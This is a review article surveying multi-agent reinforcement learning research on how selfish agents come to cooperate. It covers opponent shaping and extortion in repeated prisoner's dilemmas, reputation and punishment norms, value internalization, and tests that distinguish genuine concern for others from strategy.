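Agents may need to care about others only some of the time. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents whose relationships changed from game to game, then tested them with purely selfish rewards.

Before each two-player game, a random draw decided whether the players were on the same team. Teammates each received a mixture of both players' payoffs, in random proportions, while players who weren't teammates received only their own. The agents saw a blurred version of these proportions, and the amount of blur differed between agents, so one player might have clear information that the two were on a team while the other had little.

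The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. Cooperating was equivalent to giving up 1 unit of reward so that the other player received 2. Agents trained on selfish rewards alone learned to always defect. Those trained with random relationships learned to cooperate with each other, and kept cooperating when Baker removed the shared rewards and the blur. They also defected more often against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they had learned a form of reciprocity.

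Baker argues that an agent that can't tell whether its partner is a friend has to judge by what the partner does. This gives it a reason to return cooperation, which simple learners seldom discover when everyone around them defects. Reciprocity never appeared when teammates shared rewards equally and everyone knew the teams. Reciprocity also depended on practice against earlier versions of the agents, which gave them a wider range of partners to respond to.

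In a version with three players, one agent sat out while the other two played, then met one of them for the first time. It usually defected against a player it had seen defect and cooperated with one it had seen cooperate. Agents were less reliable when they had to keep track of several partners over a longer period.

The agents probably didn't learn to exploit each other because cooperation increased their own reward. A partner might believe it was on their team, and would respond to how they behaved. About half of the two-player training games gave each agent only its own payoff, so the agents had plenty of opportunity to learn exploitation. Their cooperation therefore seems unlikely to be a habit of caring that outlasted the shared rewards, like the generosity that Peysakhovich and Rand produced in people with long repeated games.

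Baker's agents therefore seem to have learned a strategy. When Baker tested them, their rewards did not include the other player's payoff, and they withdrew cooperation from a player that always defected. In the pay-1-give-3 game, an agent with w at 0.5 would keep cooperating with that player indefinitely, earning 2 per round by its own reward but 0 in the game's score.

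## Agents that influence how others learn, from 2018

Researchers can also get selfish agents to cooperate without changing their rewards. An independent learner treats other agents as part of the environment, so it ignores how its actions now affect what a learning partner does later. An agent that accounts for this effect can gain by making its partner more cooperative.

### Making cooperation pay for a partner

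Suppose two players repeat the pay-1-give-3 game many times. The agent never cooperates after its partner defects, and cooperates with probability s after its partner cooperates. If the partner cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, the agent cooperates in a fraction sy. Their average gains per round, compared with mutual defection, are

agent: 3y − sy

partner: 3sy − y

If the partner's rate of cooperation, y, never changed, the agent would do best never to return cooperation (s = 0), because reciprocating only lowers its reward. An independent learner treats y as fixed, so it stops reciprocating. But the partner gets back 3s on average each time it gives up 1, so it gains from cooperating if s is above 1/3. If the partner is learning, y will therefore rise when s is above 1/3, and the agent gains 3 − s from each extra act of cooperation.

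Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built this effect into a learning rule known as LOLA, which they presented at a conference in 2018. A LOLA agent adjusts its policy to maximise what it will earn after its partner's next learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the players' total discounted rewards. The agent changes its policy by

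Δθ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

where δ and η are the sizes of the agent's and the partner's learning steps. The first term is ordinary learning from one's own reward. The second multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in its partner's policy by how much the agent can strengthen the partner's incentive to make that change.

In the example above, θ₁ is s and θ₂ is y. With s at 0, y at 0.5 and average gains in place of V₁ and V₂, the first term is −0.5δ and the second is 3 × 3 × δη, so the agent starts to reciprocate if η is above about 0.06.

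Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma equivalent to giving up 1 so that the other player receives 2. Agents started from random policies and remembered one round. In 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents behaved consistently with tit for tat 81 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for pairs of independent learners. Another comparison gave these average gains per round, where mutual defection counts as 0 and mutual cooperation as 1:

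| Pair | Gains |
|---|---|
| Two independent learners | 0.01 each |
| LOLA agent and independent learner | 0.72 for LOLA, 0.46 for the independent learner |
| Two LOLA agents | 0.96 each |

LOLA also worked with neural networks in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

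LOLA's main weakness is that an agent must know its partner's policy and assume how the partner learns. When agents in the Coin Game had to estimate each other's policies from past play, the share of collected coins that were in their own colour fell to about 60 percent. LOLA also assumes that the partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant", because each expects to influence the other without adapting in return.

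Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) avoided these assumptions in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. Their agent, M-FOS, chooses a policy for a whole game, lets its partner learn from that game, and then chooses again. It learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over up to 100 of these games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which extends this work to language models, credits M-FOS with overcoming LOLA's short-sightedness. However, M-FOS learned to extort independent learners.

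### Extortion

In the table of gains above, the LOLA agent got more than the independent learner it had taught to cooperate, which hints at extortion. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) had shown that a player can impose an unequal split like this on any partner.

Take the pay-1-give-3 game again, with s at 0.6. The agent gains 3y − 0.6y, or 2.4y, and its partner gains 1.8y − y, or 0.8y. The agent therefore gains three times as much as its partner whatever the partner does. If the partner only wants to increase its own gain, it should cooperate in every round:

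| Chance that the agent returns cooperation | Agent's gain if the partner always cooperates | Partner's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit for tat) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | −0.1 |

In the last row, the agent demands so much that its partner does better by defecting. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a general formula, which for this game becomes s = (3 + χ)/(1 + 3χ), where χ is the extorter's gain divided by its partner's. Tit for tat is the fair case, where χ = 1.

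Press and Dyson simulated a learner that took small steps to improve its own score against an extorter with a fixed strategy. In all ten runs they plotted, the learner ended up giving the extorter the highest score that strategy allowed. A player who realises that the extorter might change its strategy can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, and hope for better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game.

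People often resist extortion. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, cite experiments in which people did so out of concern for fairness and lowered the extorter's payoff more than their own. Chen and Fu also show mathematically that against some fixed strategies, including Pavlov, an extorter earns most by settling for an equal split.

According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers behind M-FOS had not expected it to discover extortion.

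### How extortion turns into cooperation

When two extorters with s fixed at 0.6 play each other, each cooperates only 60 percent as often as the other, so cooperation dies out and neither gains anything. But if both keep learning, each can gain by cooperating more often, because it gets back 1.8 on average for every 1 it gives up. As both raise s towards 1, they approach tit for tat.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that cooperation can develop in this way. Their *learning-aware* agents watch a partner over many games, so they can see how it changes in response to what they do. The researchers observed three steps:

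1. Learning-aware agents learn to extort independent learners, even if they start out always defecting.
2. When two of these extorters then train together, each gives in to the other's pressure and both become cooperative.
3. In a group that contains both kinds of agent, learning-aware agents face both pressures at once. Independent learners draw them out of mutual defection and towards extortion, and other learning-aware agents push them from extortion towards cooperation.

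Groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. None of them could watch a partner learn, so they could not discover that reciprocating would make a partner more cooperative. Learning-aware agents therefore had to train with short-sighted learners to become cooperative. This also explains why M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with each other when Lu and colleagues first trained them against independent learners and gradually replaced those learners with copies of M-FOS.

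Meulemans and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates an independent learner that starts from its partner's actual policy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated learner still behaves much like the real partner, which is itself an extorter, so both pressures are present. If the agent looks many steps ahead, the simulated learner has changed too much and only the pressure to extort remains. Pairs of LOLA agents that looked many steps ahead earned little reward. When the researchers froze a policy trained with 20 steps of look-ahead and paired it with a new independent learner, it extorted that learner, so the pairs had earned little because both agents were trying to extort, not because they always defected.

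The results also held for neural networks in a two-player version of Cleanup, where agents can freeze each other with a beam. Learning-aware agents got independent learners to fire the beam less and do most of the cleaning. The independent learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. When learning-aware agents played each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly. The independent learners did not start from scratch, because they would have learned too slowly.

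### Partners that adapt during play

These methods either assume how a partner learns or need some agents to learn faster than others. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed both requirements in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They used sequence models, which are networks that take in the whole game so far before choosing each move. A game lasts 100 rounds, and in each round an agent can give up 1 point so that the other receives 2. Agents learn only from their own rewards.

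Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. A fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had, so to do well they had to work out how it behaved from its moves and adjust before the game ended. The network's weights stay the same during a game, but its behaviour changes as it sees more moves. Machine learning researchers call this in-context learning.

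The researchers trained some agents with A2C, a standard actor-critic method, without pretraining. They trained others with predictive policy improvement (PPI), in which a network predicts how a game will continue and the agent favours moves that lead to more reward in simulated continuations. They first trained the PPI network on 200,000 simulated games between random fixed strategies. PPI agents used no human data, but they had seen many examples of how players respond to each other before they began learning from reward.

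Both methods gave the same pattern over ten random seeds:

| Partners during training | Result |
|---|---|
| Learning agents and fixed strategies, not identified | Cooperation between learning agents |
| Learning agents and fixed strategies, identified at the start | Mutual defection |
| Learning agents only | Mutual defection |

To identify a partner, the researchers gave the agent either the fixed strategy's probabilities or a signal that the partner was another learner. An agent with this information doesn't need to adapt to its partner's moves, so its partner has little opportunity to influence it. Without fixed strategies, agents have no reason to learn to adapt. In this last condition, the researchers also changed PPI's pretraining by replacing the fixed strategies with random moves, so A2C gives the cleaner comparison.

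The ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient) don't rule out a simpler explanation. Agents might learn to cooperate with fixed strategies that happen to reciprocate, then treat other learners the same way because they can't tell them apart. That cooperation would also disappear if agents could identify their partners. However, most random strategies give an agent little reason to cooperate. If a strategy responds only to the agent's last move, with one random probability of cooperating after cooperation and another after defection, cooperating is the better choice against only one in eight such strategies.

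Weis and colleagues also tested the extortion mechanism more directly. They trained a PPI agent against fixed strategies, froze it, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. When two such extorters trained together, each got the other to cooperate more during a game, and further training strengthened this effect until they cooperated.

The same test was less successful with A2C. Pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some of the five runs later fell into defection, so the best evidence for mutual extortion comes from the pretrained agents. The A2C agents do show that cooperation in the mixed group doesn't require pretraining. However, the researchers searched for the best settings for each A2C experiment, and cooperation may not emerge as readily with other settings.

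A single agent can also push its partners to cooperate. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) built an agent that sees only its own reward and estimates its partner's expected reward as if it were in the partner's position. It learns one policy that adds this estimate to its own expected reward and another that subtracts it, and switches between them depending on how cooperative its partner is. Standard learners that would otherwise have defected learned to cooperate with it, even when both sides were still learning. They did so only because cooperating earned them more, whereas the designers had built an incentive to cooperate into the agent itself.

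### Cooperation under pressure

Agents that learn to cooperate in this way can cooperate with each other almost all the time as a strategy, without any concern for their partners. They start by trying to exploit one another, and cooperate when the other side can resist. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the neural-network agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained got independent learners to cooperate early in a series of games and exploited them towards the end. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained mostly defected once they had recognised a fixed strategy that did not reciprocate.

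Which side adapts faster also matters. Hilbe and colleagues simulated two populations, such as animals and the microbes living inside them, that evolved while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with each other. When the microbes evolved faster, they adjusted to whatever their hosts did, and the hosts evolved to extort them. In one simulation, the hosts got more than 90 percent of the gains.

One reply is that human reciprocity may have begun similarly. Trivers's account of reciprocal altruism also starts from exchanges that benefit both sides, and evolutionary models show how extortion could have contributed. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations of a single population, extorters did no worse than defectors when the two met, so extorters could spread by chance where everyone defected. Once defectors were rare, Pavlov players took over if the population was large enough. *From extortion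 to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that generous strategies, which forgive some defection, can also replace extorters in all but the smallest populations.

These models explain only strategies, but McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, also let the learners' goals evolve. In a game where players could give up 1 so that their partner gained 2, only about 6 percent of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating. The researchers then replaced one learner in each pair with one that tried to raise the pair's total payoff when the two were doing about equally well, and to narrow the gap when they weren't. Most of these pairs cooperated, because the new learner came to reward cooperation and its selfish partner adapted. When goals evolved much more slowly than strategies, selection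 favoured the learner that pursued total payoff and fairness. McAvoy and colleagues also found that selfish learning could not fully explain how people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which earning more conflicted with fairness.

So human reciprocity could have started with mutual pressure and later become something people value. But in this model, concern for others developed because selection changed the learners' goals. The agents trained by Meulemans, Weis and their colleagues did not go through such a change, and their goal was always to increase their own reward.

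## Partner choice, reputation and punishment, from 2019

Two agents that keep meeting can push each other towards cooperation. In a larger group, an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice, so a cheat can move on before anyone retaliates. People deal with cheats by avoiding them, warning others about them or punishing them. Since 2019, researchers have given self-interested learning agents ways to do the same.

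### Choosing a partner

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), Q-learners play the pay-1-give-3 game with the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In each round, every agent picks a partner, who can't refuse, and the two play once. Agents can see each other's last move. They learn one policy for picking partners and another for playing, and only playing earns reward.

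An agent's play can depend only on its partner's last move, so it can always cooperate, always defect, copy that move (tit for tat) or do the opposite. Unlike in standard tit for tat, the partner may have made that move against a different agent.

When the researchers paired agents at random, the agents soon learned to defect and never stopped. When agents could choose, they went through four phases:

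| Training episodes | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2,500 | They have not yet learned to pick good partners, and they defect |
| From about 2,500 | They pick partners that cooperated last time, mostly to exploit them |
| From about 5,000 | They learn to defect against partners that defected last time, so exploitation falls and cooperation slowly spreads |
| From about 15,000 | Most games end in mutual cooperation, and tit for tat is the most common strategy |

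In the second phase, exploiters give cooperators a chance to compete. All agents prefer cooperators as partners, so cooperators play far more games than defectors, which roughly makes up for their low earnings per game.

Among tit-for-tat players, an agent that defects gains 1, then loses 3 when its next partner defects in return. The same would be true with random partners, so partner choice seems to matter mainly at the start, when nearly everyone defects. It lets cooperators find each other then, much as they meet within Axelrod and Hamilton's small clusters of tit-for-tat players.

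The payoff scale probably helps cooperation too. Adding 1 to every payoff makes no difference when all agents play equally often, but here popular agents play more. An exploited cooperator gets 0 for each extra game. If it lost 1 instead, each extra game with an exploiter would lower its total payoff, and cooperation might be harder to start.

The designers added no motive to help or to punish, but they did supply an accurate public record of everyone's last move. Cooperation also depended on the exploration rate. Agents that explored too little didn't reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes, while those that explored too much went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end.

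Choosing partners by a record of one move has two weaknesses. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that a cheat could cooperate once to attract a partner and then exploit it. A tit-for-tat player that defects against a cheat also looks like a cheat itself, so fewer agents pick it next time. In the third phase, agents that always cooperated earned the most, because tit-for-tat players restrained the defectors and earned less as a result.

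### A rule for judging others

A better record would take into account whom an agent defected against. In models of reputation, a social norm is a rule that gives each agent a good or bad standing after every encounter. Under the norm known as Stern Judging, an agent's new standing depends on its own move and its partner's standing:

| The agent's move | Partner in good standing | Partner in bad standing |
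|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Good | Bad |
| Defect | Bad | Good |

Unlike under image scoring, an agent that refuses to help a cheat keeps its good standing.

Suppose everyone plays the pay-1-give-3 game and helps only partners in good standing. An agent that refuses to help a good partner saves 1, but its standing turns bad and its next partner refuses to help it, so it misses out on 3. It can then recover its standing by helping a good partner. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if γ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for tit for tat, even if the agent never meets anyone twice.

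Universal defection is also stable, because a good standing brings no benefit if nobody responds to it. The labels also get their meaning only from how agents respond to them. Agents could just as well help only partners labelled bad, since under Stern Judging anyone who helps a bad partner is also labelled bad and so qualifies for help.

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether learners find the cooperative outcome. Ten Q-learners met at random while a central judge assigned each a good or bad standing using the Stern Judging norm. In a game where giving up 1 gives the partner 5, an evolutionary model with the same norm predicts about 70 percent cooperation, but the Q-learners cooperated hardly more than when the judge gave everyone a bad standing. Even when the partner received 10, cooperation reached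 only about 40 percent.

The evolutionary model starts with complete strategies, such as helping only good partners, and players copy whoever does well. Q-learners have to learn such a strategy from their own experience. At first, other agents behave erratically, so a good standing brings no better treatment and defecting earns more. Once everyone defects, a good standing still brings no benefit, so agents have no experience of it being useful.

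The researchers then added fixed agents that never learn and help only partners in good standing. When two of the ten agents were fixed, the other eight reliably learned to cooperate.

A short calculation gives about the same threshold. Suppose one learner helps a good partner while all the other learners defect. It gives up 1, and its good standing earns it 5 only if its next partner is a fixed agent. Helping is therefore worthwhile if more than a fifth of its possible partners are fixed, which is again the ratio of cost to benefit. With two fixed agents among its nine possible partners, the share is 22 percent. In the pay-1-give-3 game, the share would have to exceed a third.

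The learners adopted the fixed agents' strategy instead of helping everyone, since helping a partner in bad standing would have cost them their own.

Another remedy was to reward each agent partly for what it would earn against a copy of itself. This made agents more willing to cooperate, but some helped only partners labelled good and others only partners labelled bad, so cooperation stopped at about 75 percent. Cooperation rose to at least 90 percent when one agent in twenty was also given a fixed strategy.

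Learning was harder still without a central judge. A randomly chosen agent judged each encounter without reward, so agents had to learn both how to assign standings and how to use them. They ended up defecting. With half the population fixed, the learners cooperated only 30 percent of the time. Adding the reward for playing well against a copy of themselves raised this to 80 percent, and most groups settled on a simpler norm under which cooperators are good and defectors are bad.

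Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, again found a gap between theory and learning. They simulated 50 Q-learners in a game where a donor could give up 1 so that the recipient got 10. Several norms that should support cooperation in theory did not do so reliably, but Stern Judging came close to the prediction. When recipients got less, the outcome depended on how many agents started with estimates that favoured helping good partners.

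The learning rule may explain why Stern Judging did better here than in 2021. Smit and Santos's agents credit any help they receive to their own last decision as a donor. This builds in the connection between helping others and receiving help, which the earlier agents had to learn.

Experience with easier games may also help. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained deep Q-learners on a range of public goods games, including some where contributing is in an agent's own interest. Stern Judging increased cooperation even without fixed agents, perhaps because those games already gave agents a reason to contribute. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) builds reputation into the learning process itself by making an agent's exploration depend on it.

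### Who will punish

Agents can also make defection unprofitable by punishing it. But punishing usually costs something, and everyone would rather leave it to somebody else.

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested this in groups of five deep Q-learners. Each agent played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner, and the researchers compared random partners with partners that agents chose by reputation. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), members of another pair (third-party punishment), or both, depending on the experiment. Punishing cost the punisher 10 and the target 3. To encourage agents to punish defectors, the designers paid them for it:

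| Payment for punishing a defector | Punisher's net result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3 | Agents do not learn to punish, and cooperation fails |
| 12 | +2 | Agents learn to punish defectors, and cooperation spreads |

Punishing a defector also improved an agent's reputation, which could attract partners, but this benefit did not make up for a loss of 3. Unlike the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, these agents punished only when the designers made it profitable.

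With the higher reward, groups cooperated most when they could use both kinds of punishment, but they earned the least because agents kept punishing some cooperators by mistake and each encounter gave them two chances to do it. Groups with only direct punishment cooperated slightly less and earned the most. They punished cooperators often at first, but nearly stopped once they had learned that only punishing defectors was rewarded.

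### Why a pointless rule can help

Some human rules, such as dress codes, have no obvious practical purpose. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how such rules might help learners in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). They first posted the paper in 2020 as *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*.

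Eight agents walk around a map and eat berries of different colours, each worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous. They earn the usual reward at first, but 100 steps later the poison takes effect, and further berries earn only 1 point. The delay makes it hard for an agent to work out which berry was to blame. (People have had similar problems. Eating maize without first soaking it in an alkaline solution damages health over the long term, and many cultures that depend on maize soak it without knowing why.)

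Agents can also fire a beam that costs the shooter 20 points and the target 35. When an agent eats a taboo berry, it changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it can't see the change itself. Anyone who hits a marked agent gains 15 points instead of losing 20. The researchers compared three conditions:

| Condition | Taboo berries |
|---|---|
| No rules | None |
| Important rule | The poisonous berry |
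| Silly rule | The poisonous berry and a harmless one |

The taboo on poisonous berries helped agents learn to avoid them, because a hit from the beam comes much sooner than the effects of the poison. Groups earned more reward with this rule than without it, even after subtracting the reward lost to enforcement. Adding the silly rule raised their reward further, although agents were then also punished for eating harmless food.

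Köster and colleagues explain this by the difference between enforcing a rule and obeying it. Enforcing any rule takes the same skill of noticing a marked agent, getting close and aiming, whereas agents have to learn to avoid each taboo berry separately. A second taboo produces more offenders, so agents get more practice at punishing. They then punish poison-eaters more reliably, which makes it easier for everyone to learn to avoid the poison.

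The 2020 version reports this benefit in the middle stages of learning. That makes sense, because once agents can enforce and obey the important rule, the silly rule only wastes food and effort.

The agents learned from scratch to move, punish and comply, using their own rewards. The designers chose the taboos, made offenders visible and gave agents a motive to punish by awarding 15 points for each offender punished. Agents also had a selfish reason to comply. The experiment therefore shows how agents might learn to enforce an existing rule, but not where a rule or the wish to enforce it comes from.

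There was also no social dilemma, because berries were plentiful and avoiding poison was in each agent's own interest. But Dasgupta and Musolesi cite simulations of a social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, in which third-party punishment promoted cooperation among up to 128 Q-learners.

### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky and colleagues left open what the rules would be. Their agents can see every sanction anyone in the group imposes. Each agent has a classifier, a network that sorts examples into categories, which learns from these sanctions what the group approves and disapproves of. The researchers also gave each agent a motive to punish in line with its group.

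A norm can form under this arrangement without anyone choosing it. If several agents happen to punish the same behaviour, the others learn to classify it as disapproved and punish it too. Agents then have a selfish reason to avoid the behaviour, because it gets them punished. Chudek and Henrich's norm-psychology would work similarly in people.

Norms emerged in these groups but benefited them only under some conditions. The classifier learns what others punish and gets no information about whether punishing it does any good.

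### When the caregiver leaves

An agent that obeys a rule only to avoid punishment should eventually stop obeying it once the punishment ends. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests a similar test for people, in which the less someone's compliance depends on outside reward, the more they count as following the norm for its own sake.

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built an agent that keeps behaving as it was trained to after the outside reward stops. The agent moves around a small grid and loses 0.045 in reward for each step forward. A caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square, but the environment gives no reward for this.

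After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver leaves. An ordinary learner soon stops going to the square, because moving is still penalized and no longer brings a reward.

The other agent has a second network, which learns from the caregiver's past rewards to predict how much the caregiver would approve of each action in each situation. When the caregiver leaves, the agent uses these predictions as its reward. It keeps reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver stays.

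The second network also lets the agent keep learning in unfamiliar places. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and moved the agents to grids with five obstacles. The agent that learned from predicted approval did better than one whose policy was frozen after the first stage, and about as well as one that still received the caregiver's rewards.

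In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent for helping a second player. A boulder blocked that player's path to its goal, and the agent had to pick up the boulder and move it aside. The agent received a reward only when the player reached the goal. After the caregiver left, an ordinary learner stopped helping, but the agent with the approval model kept helping on new maps.

This comes closer to a value than tit for tat does. The agent gives up reward to help, gets nothing back from the environment and keeps helping even though its policy is still learning. But the approval model learns only while the caregiver is present. If it also learned during the caregiver's absence, it would presumably come to predict no approval, and the agent would stop helping. The helping lasts because the designers stopped updating the model once the caregiver was gone and counted its predictions as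 reward. They also made the caregiver's approval rewarding to the agent to begin with.

The infants whose extra helping outlasted the encouragement in Dahl and colleagues' study may also have internalised the adult's approval, but it might just be the delay before a habit fades. (Steven Byrnes also gives approval an important role in his account of human social drives.)

An agent can also internalise the wrong thing. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the approval model on only a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to move in loops, and its predicted approval rose while it reached the green square less often. They also point out that if the caregiver had rewarded the agent for moving the boulder, it might have learned to value moving boulders rather than helping.

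### Bad norms can be stable too

These mechanisms don't require the norm to be a good one. In the berry game, eating a harmless berry earns an agent 4 points and being hit loses it 35. An agent should therefore avoid a taboo berry if its chance of being hit for eating it is above about 11 percent, whether or not the taboo helps anyone. The agent with the approval model would likewise learn to value whatever its caregiver rewarded, which in the first experiment was standing on a green square.

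In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) argue that sanctions can steer selfish learners towards any behaviour. Their agents choose between roles, and some roles that the group needs earn little reward. A table of rules sets how much an agent in one role must reward or fine an agent in another. The researchers start with random rules, change them slightly and keep any change that improves the group's score. The resulting rules transfer reward to agents in the necessary but poorly rewarded roles.

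The agents always pursue their own reward, and the rules are useful because they are selected for the group's benefit. Other rules would be just as binding. Yaman and colleagues give the example of a norm that encourages farmers to become soldiers, which might save a group under attack but would leave a peaceful one short of farmers.

A norm can also benefit some members of a population at the expense of others. Smit and Santos divided their population into a 90 percent majority and a 10 percent minority, and allowed norms to have different rules for judging behaviour within and between the groups. Some norms can sustain an outcome in which majority members cooperate only with one another and the minority always defects. If the majority always defects, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, perhaps because they meet each other too rarely to gain much from a good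 reputation. Stern Judging, applied equally to everyone, supported both cooperation and fairness.

Agents may also develop unfair norms without a judge. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, addressed this by changing the reward. Four agents gather berries and can throw them to one another. An agent gains 0.4 when it improves the position of whoever is worst off, and loses 0.4 when it could have but didn't. The worst-off agent did better under the norms that emerged than under those of agents without this reward, but the designers had built concern for the worst off into the reward.

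## Testing whether an agent has a value or only a strategy, from 2021

An agent that avoids taboo berries may have come to dislike them, or it may only be avoiding the beam that hits anyone who eats one. Both motives lead to the same behaviour while other agents enforce the taboo, so researchers can't tell them apart by watching the agent in training. They have to put the agent in a situation where the two motives lead to different actions.

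Suppose the pay-1-give-3 game comes with a fine of 2 for defecting. A selfish agent's reward is its own payoff, while a caring agent's reward also includes half of the other player's payoff. This is how much reward each gains by cooperating instead of defecting:

| | Fine of 2 | No fine |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent | +1 | −1 |
| Caring agent | +2.5 | +0.5 |

Both agents cooperate every time while the fine is in place. Once it is removed, only the caring agent still has a reason to cooperate, but the selfish agent will switch to defecting only if it can observe that the fine has gone or if it is still learning. If its policy is frozen and its observations are unchanged, it will keep cooperating and appear to care.

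With no fine, and the benefit to the other player still 3, even the caring agent stops helping once the cost rises above 1.5. An agent that gives the other player's payoff a weight of w stops when the cost exceeds 3w, so the cost at which it stops is a rough measure of how much it cares.

### Taking the incentive away

Several experiments described earlier include a test of this kind. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent kept helping after its caregiver left, because it treated predicted approval as reward. Baker's agents kept cooperating without shared rewards, but they were playing a repeated game in which cooperation still benefited them.

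The end of a repeated game also helps show whether an agent values cooperation or only uses it as a strategy, because a partner can no longer retaliate. Meulemans and colleagues' agents started exploiting their partners at that point, while Duggins and colleagues' agents were less selfish on the last turn if their reward took the other player into account. In all these experiments, agents kept helping without an outside incentive only if their designers had made helping rewarding in itself.

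### Raising the cost

Mao and colleagues made helping harder by adapting a method from animal research, in which an animal has to respond 2, then 4, then 8, then 16 times for the same reward. The point at which the animal gives up measures how much it wants the reward.

Mao and colleagues put a strip of desert in their orchard between the red fruit and the yellow fruit, which the short agent needs. The tall agent can eat either kind, but it can't eat while it crosses the desert to help. They counted it as helping when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

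The agents trained on deserts up to 15 squares wide, then were tested on widths from 0 to 20, including some they had never seen. Their networks stayed fixed during the test, but the agents had a memory and had practised with many widths, so they could adjust to each one. This avoids part of the problem with frozen policies.

Mao and colleagues compared three tall agents with different amounts of guilt, the penalty β for being ahead:

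| Guilt β | Helping as the desert widens |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | Declines, but stays highest |
| 0.5 | Declines, and stays below the first agent |
| 0.25 | Stops as soon as the cost rises |

The order matches the motives the designers built in, which suggests that the test measures something real. But without a morally neutral behaviour for comparison, the test can't rule out that the agents generally ignore what a behaviour makes them give up. Mao and colleagues doubt that their agents would have behaved differently if the short agent had been absent.

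### Meeting strangers

Agents that cooperate may also have adapted to the particular partners they trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests this with 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Agents train together in a game for a billion steps, then play it with strangers that the researchers have trained separately to behave in certain ways, such as eating apples without ever cleaning the river. The agents can't learn during the test.

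Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own reward and others on a reward that the whole group shared. The table gives the average reward per tested agent for V-MPO, the learning method with the best overall results:

| Game and partners | Own reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, training partners | 0 | 189 |
| Clean Up, three of seven players never clean | 0 | 28 |
| Commons Harvest, training partners | 16 | 66 |
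| Commons Harvest, six of sixteen players over-harvest and attack | 16 | 13 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, training partners | 7 | 19 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, two of eight players defect | 7 | 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, the other seven players cooperate | 21 | 6 |

Agents trained on a shared reward lose most of the gains from cooperation when they play with strangers who don't cooperate. In Clean Up they keep about 15 percent of those gains, and in the other two games they do slightly worse than selfish agents. Some loss is unavoidable when nearly half the players never clean, but Leibo and colleagues also found that defectors could easily exploit agents that had met only cooperators in training.

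The agents in the last row earned only 6 among seven cooperators, which exploitation doesn't explain. An agent that shares everyone's reward may learn to leave the work to others, which Leibo and colleagues mention as a common problem. They also filled whole games with copies of a single agent, and in Clean Up this lowered the shared-reward agents' average from 189 to 14, presumably because only some of them had learned to clean.

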